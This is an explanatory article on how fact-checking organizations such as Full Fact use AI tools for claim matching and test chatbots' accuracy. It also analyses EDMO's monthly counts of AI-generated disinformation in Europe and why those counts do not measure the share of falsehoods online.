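The software then checks whether Full Fact has already dealt with the claim about waiting lists, a step known as claim matching. It converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The more closely two vectors point in the same direction, the more similar the sentences should be. In practice, this method often mixed up different people or different places, so a claim about waiting lists in Wales could look like a match for one about England. Full Fact's engineers added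 software that recognizes names and parts of speech, then trained a neural network to estimate how likely two sentences are to match.

If there is a match, fact-checkers can respond while the minister is still speaking, or ask for a correction later. Newtral, Maldita and two news agencies, EFE and AFP, also use matching in WhatsApp chatbots for the public, which compare a user's question with published fact checks and send back any that fit.

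If there is no match, a fact-checker looks for the source of the 200,000 figure, researches the background and, where appropriate, asks the minister for a response. Full Fact's staff write and edit the article themselves.

In February 2025, Full Fact said that more than 40 organizations in 30 countries used its tools every day. Its *Annual Review 2025* puts the number of users for the year at 29 organizations in 14 countries. The documents may count users differently, and some organizations may also have stopped using the tools in a year when many lost income.

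### Why Full Fact does not ask a model for the verdict

Full Fact asks generative models questions they can answer from the text provided, such as who is claiming what in an article or whether two claims mean essentially the same thing. It said in 2025 that it never asks them "Is this claim true?", because the answer depends on knowledge of the world and on reasoning, and no model was reliable enough at either. Andrew Dudfield, its head of AI, gave Poynter another reason that year: most of the organization's past fact checks had involved "brand new information", which fact-checkers got by consulting experts and comparing sources.

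The argument about reasoning is dated, because models have become much better at it since early 2025 and many now search the web before they answer. But tests in early 2026 still found many errors. For the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims that were spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard picked false claims on controversial topics, so the error rate for ordinary questions could be lower. AI companies have also released better models since then.

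Full Fact asks chatbots about the claims it checks, but only to test their accuracy. Since February 2026, its reporters have put a neutral question about each claim to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing, so that the chatbots can't draw on Full Fact's own answer. Full Fact found multiple errors. Grok, for example, misidentified an AI-generated image of burning ambulances as a photo of a real arson attack in London. Full Fact concluded that chatbots are not a "foolproof" way to check claims, especially when news is breaking.

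Chatbots check facts better when given good evidence. In *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center calls a curated database currently the most promising approach to automated fact-checking. The model then only has to decide whether a text supports a claim, which is close to what Full Fact already uses its models for.

Full Fact's rule therefore still makes sense for new claims. A model with web search can find a published figure for waiting lists, but not one that the health service hasn't released. The case for the rule is weaker when reliable evidence is already online, and it will weaken further as models improve.

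### Invented sources, smaller languages and cost

The fact-checkers Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed had found fabricated sources and citations when using AI. Such errors are especially serious under the Code's sourcing rules, and checking for them can use up the time that AI saves. A Norwegian fact-checker told Dierickx and colleagues that looking for invented material would create "a lot of additional work".

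Even a correct answer has limited use if nobody can trace it to a source, because readers must be able to repeat the check. The people Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed also struggled with the uncertainty of models' answers, which can change when someone repeats a question. Some tools estimate the probability that AI made an image, but Pablo Hernández of Maldita told Cuartielles, "We cannot say that something is 80% or 90% false".

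Language is another weak point. Sohr and Piccato wrote that the dominance of English-language tools and the difficulty of hiring AI specialists are obstacles particularly for fact-checkers in poorer countries. A fact-checker who works in several parts of Africa told Bozkurt and colleagues that platforms' AI often misunderstands questions or takes them out of context, because companies develop it in one part of the world. OjoPúblico in Peru, however, uses AI to produce fact checks in indigenous languages. Full Fact introduced its tools to 25 Arabic-speaking organizations, many of which then monitored live events for the first time. The organizations have published more than 200 fact checks of claims they found with the tools.

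Cost limits which AI tools fact-checkers can buy or build. FactReview in Greece had to suspend work on a chatbot because it ran out of funding, Cuartielles reports. Even Newtral, one of the best-equipped organizations in that study, said it lacked the time and resources to expand its use of AI faster. A fact-checker in Finland said in 2022 that their organization had too few people to learn and set up automated tools. Organizations that have just cut staff may find AI most appealing, but they also have the fewest people to set it up.

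In the 2025 edition, only 4 organizations (2.9%) had a formal agreement with an AI company, down from 7 the year before. Most organizations (62.8%) did not block AI companies from copying their websites, and another 22.6% were not sure whether they did.

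## How often fact-checkers meet AI-generated falsehoods

For the 2025 edition, the IFCN asked organizations how significant a challenge deepfakes and synthetic media were to their work. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video of people, and synthetic media is a broader term for AI-generated content. Among respondents, 49.6% called them a major challenge, 42.3% a moderate one, and 7.3% a minor one or none at all.

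These answers measure how difficult fact-checkers find AI-generated content. No edition reports how often they encounter it, and the frequency can't be inferred from the answers. A newsroom might call deepfakes a major challenge because it spent a week on the one cloned recording of a politician's voice it received that year, or because it dismissed thirty crude AI images in a month, at ten minutes each.

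Respondents also rated deepfakes separately from other problems, so their answers don't show how worries about deepfakes compare with worries about money. Most organizations named funding when asked to pick up to three challenges, but the list did not include deepfakes. Only 5.8% chose "other", so at most 8 organizations could have written in deepfakes, though some may have had them in mind when they chose "access to technology or tools".

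### A monthly count in Europe

Counts of published fact checks come closer to measuring how often fact-checkers encounter AI-generated falsehoods. The longest-running monthly count cited here comes from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body whose network of fact-checking organizations includes AFP, Maldita and Newtral. Each month EDMO sends the network's members a questionnaire and adds up how many fact-checking articles they published and how many of those dealt with content made or altered with AI.

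The questionnaire began to cover more countries outside the EU with EDMO's report on June, *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). It now goes to more than 70 organizations, 46 of which answered for June. The AI count still covers only the EU and Norway, where 32 of the 46 work.

The July figures below come from an article in the Portuguese newspaper Jornal Económico, *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026). The other figures come from EDMO's own publications.

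| Month | Organizations | Fact-checking articles | Articles on AI-made or AI-altered content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | – | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| November 2025 | – | 1,486 | 205 | 14% |
| December 2025 | 38 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| January 2026 | 34 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% |
| February 2026 | 32 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% |
| March 2026 | 34 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| April 2026 | 34 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% |
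| May 2026 | 32 | 1,558 | 175 | 11% |
| June 2026 | 32 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| July 2026 | 30 | 1,397 | 253 | 18% |

Dividing the AI articles by the number of organizations gives an average of roughly 5 to 10 per organization per month. News agencies publish far more than small teams, so a typical member probably publishes fewer.

### Records, then a fall

EDMO (2025) called October's 12% a record, and its next brief (2025) reported a new record in November. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026), which covers December, described a steady increase and gave two main reasons: emotional AI content earns money on social media, and it helps to polarize public debate.

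The increase ended in January. By May the share had fallen to 11%, slightly lower than at the start of the series, and by July it was back up to 18%. Ten months of data is too little to distinguish a long-term trend from the effects of current events, especially without figures for the same months a year earlier.

How often fact-checkers meet AI-generated falsehoods depends partly on the news. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) found that 39% of all fact-checking articles in March dealt with that war. People used AI to fake strikes on Tel Aviv and the surrender of an Israeli battalion to Hezbollah. In April, articles about the war fell from 665 to 174, and articles about AI content fell from 338 to 236.

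EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) suggested that April's drop was due to the lack of a new crisis and OpenAI's decision to discontinue Sora, its video-generating app. The first explanation fits the later figures better. EDMO's *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026) recorded a further fall in May, but the share then rose for two months without Sora. EDMO thought the World Cup probably caused June's increase, because people were making AI videos of fans in the stands, many of them sexualized. The monthly count gives these videos the same weight as more serious fakes, such as those of missile strikes.

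AI content was still prominent in the autumn. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) lists the five false stories that circulated most widely in Europe in September. One consisted of AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet. Another, which EDMO describes as "misleading or AI generated", showed Ukrainians being taken to the front by force.

The organizations that answer also change from month to month. The German news agency dpa contributed every month from December to June except February and June, the two months with the lowest totals in that period. The number of AI articles fell by 35% between January and February, from 325 to 211, but much of that drop came from the smaller total, and their share fell by only three percentage points. Shares are therefore safer to compare than raw numbers, although they can still shift if an organization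 that checks many AI videos skips a month.

### What the count includes

EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026) states in a heading that one in five verified false claims in January "is generated with AI". This goes further than the data, which include real images altered with AI and count fact-checking articles rather than distinct claims. If fact-checkers in twelve countries each debunk the same fake video, the total rises by twelve. AI fakes that cross borders easily, such as videos with no dialogue, could therefore make up a larger share of articles than of distinct false claims.

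Many popular false stories also mix AI-generated content with material taken out of context. Three of the four that spread most widely in the EU in January involved videos and images that EDMO labels "AI or out of context", such as footage of Venezuelans celebrating the capture of Nicolás Maduro. An article that debunks five clips, one of them made with AI, could reasonably be counted as AI-related or not. The briefs' method notes give no rule for such cases, so members may treat them differently.

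Fact-checkers also have to spend time on false claims that real footage is AI-generated, which EDMO calls "reverse disinformation". In March, social media users passed off genuine video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as AI-generated to support a rumor that he was dead. An article about that video doesn't fit the count's definition because nobody used AI to make or alter the footage, even though the falsehood would make little sense if deepfakes didn't exist. Such cases may help explain why so many fact-checkers call deepfakes a challenge when AI content takes up a fifth of their articles or less.

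The other four-fifths show how much deception needs no AI. GLOBSEC, a think tank that writes part of EDMO's monthly report, found that reusing authentic material in a false context was a dominant cross-border pattern in June. In one case, a two-year-old video of a child stamping on a rainbow flag in Vilnius reappeared on X without its date, a day before the main Pride march in Warsaw. Accounts across Europe reposted it more than 80 times in three days, and those posts had over 3.3 million views.

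### How fact-checkers decide that AI was involved

Every count of AI-generated falsehoods depends on someone recognizing the AI content. In another case from June, GLOBSEC examined a network of Instagram accounts that used religious and anti-immigration posts to send people to online shops. It checked the images' metadata (information stored in the file), filenames that read like instructions to an image generator, and visual inconsistencies. It concluded that generative AI, including Google's Nano Banana, had produced at least some of the marketing images, but added that this did not mean the products were fake.

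Such clues are easy to lose. Platforms often strip metadata when users upload a picture, files are easy to rename, and image generators make fewer visible mistakes each year. Detection software often can't determine whether an image is AI-generated either.

Fact-checkers often don't need to know whether AI was involved. In May, they dealt with a video said to show the evacuation of the US embassy in Kyiv. If the embassy was never evacuated, the claim is false whether the video came from an AI model, a film set or another city. Readers get an answer sooner this way, but the counts of AI-generated falsehoods become less reliable, because they may leave out articles that rate a claim false without establishing how the video was made.

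Grok mistook an AI image for a real photo in Full Fact's tests, and it has also been wrong about real footage. EDMO reported that during the war on Iran, Grok's replies to users misidentified video of a devastated school in Minab, Iran, as footage from Pakistan or Afghanistan.

### Other counts

Full Fact, which is not part of EDMO's count, found 4 suspected AI cases in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025, but it does not present this as a rigorous comparison. Its staff may have become quicker to suspect AI over that year, and the share of posts suspected to be AI can't be calculated without the total number they examined.

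O'Leary (2026) wrote in *What's the harm?*, an article for Full Fact, that false AI content is a "fast-growing share of everything fact checkers investigate". EDMO's figures support this for the winter of 2025–26 but not for the following spring. The article introduces a study by Full Fact and the University of Westminster of 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation, which people saw tens of millions of times. A collection like this can show what AI fakes are about and how far they spread, but not what share of fact-checkers' work they make up, because it includes only AI cases.

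The share of claims involving AI was much higher in ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report*, an automated count. In early 2026, it was about 32% of claims from 41 organizations. The site uses broad terms to search a Google database of fact checks that carry the ClaimReview tag, and Google's Gemini model then sorts each claim by type, method, subject and other categories.

EDMO's latest figures at that point were between 17% and 20%, so the gap is smaller than it would be using June's 15%. It is still large, but both counts could be correct because they cover different material.

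Suppose that fact-checkers everywhere find AI in 4% of the politicians' statements they check and in 44% of the viral posts. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the mix matters:

| | Politicians' statements | Viral posts | AI cases | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection A | 600 | 400 | 24 + 176 = 200 | 20% |
| Collection B | 300 | 700 | 12 + 308 = 320 | 32% |

AI is equally common in each kind of material in both example collections, but the second contains more viral posts. The real collections differ in this way and in others. EDMO covers the EU and Norway, while the Google database includes fact checks from anywhere, as long as the publisher adds the tag and the search terms match them. EDMO counts articles, while ImageWhisperer counts claims.

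The definitions may differ too. "Involving AI" could cover a false rumor about a chatbot or a real video that people wrongly call AI-generated, neither of which belongs in EDMO's count. EDMO relies on the organizations that did the checking, whereas ImageWhisperer relies on a model that sorts short records of their work. Even a fairly good classifier can overstate the size of a small category. If 15% of claims involved AI, a model that caught all of them but mislabeled one in five of the rest would report 32%. There is no evidence that Gemini makes that many mistakes here, but ruling that out would require checking a sample of its labels by hand.

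### Why none of these is the share of falsehoods online

Fact-checkers see only a small part of what circulates, and they do not pick it at random, so EDMO's 20% does not mean that AI produces a fifth of all false content.

Suppose 10,000 false posts appear in a month and 500 of them, or 5%, use AI. Fact-checkers have time to check 100. They prefer posts that are spreading fast and that they can clearly disprove, and AI videos often meet both conditions, so they check 20 of the AI posts and 80 of the others. AI then accounts for 20% of fact checks, four times its share of the falsehoods.

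If there were also 5,000 AI fakes so convincing, or so obscure, that nobody reported them, the total would rise to 15,000 false posts, and 5,500 of them, or about 37%, would use AI. Fact-checkers would still publish the same 100 articles, and the AI share of those articles would still be 20%, even though the true share of false posts using AI would be about seven times as high as before.

It is therefore unknown whether the count is too high or too low. Several things raise it, including the appeal of a striking video and Meta's payments, which reward checks of viral posts. Undetected fakes lower it, as does material that fact-checkers rarely see, such as messages in private chats.

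These pressures can also change over time. If Meta paid for fewer checks, organizations might return to politicians' speeches, and the share of their articles about AI content would fall even if the amount of it online stayed the same. Better image generators could also lower the share, because fact-checkers are less likely to notice a fake that looks real. To estimate the true share, researchers would need to draw posts at random from a platform, weight them by how many people saw them, and check every one, including those that nobody had flagged.
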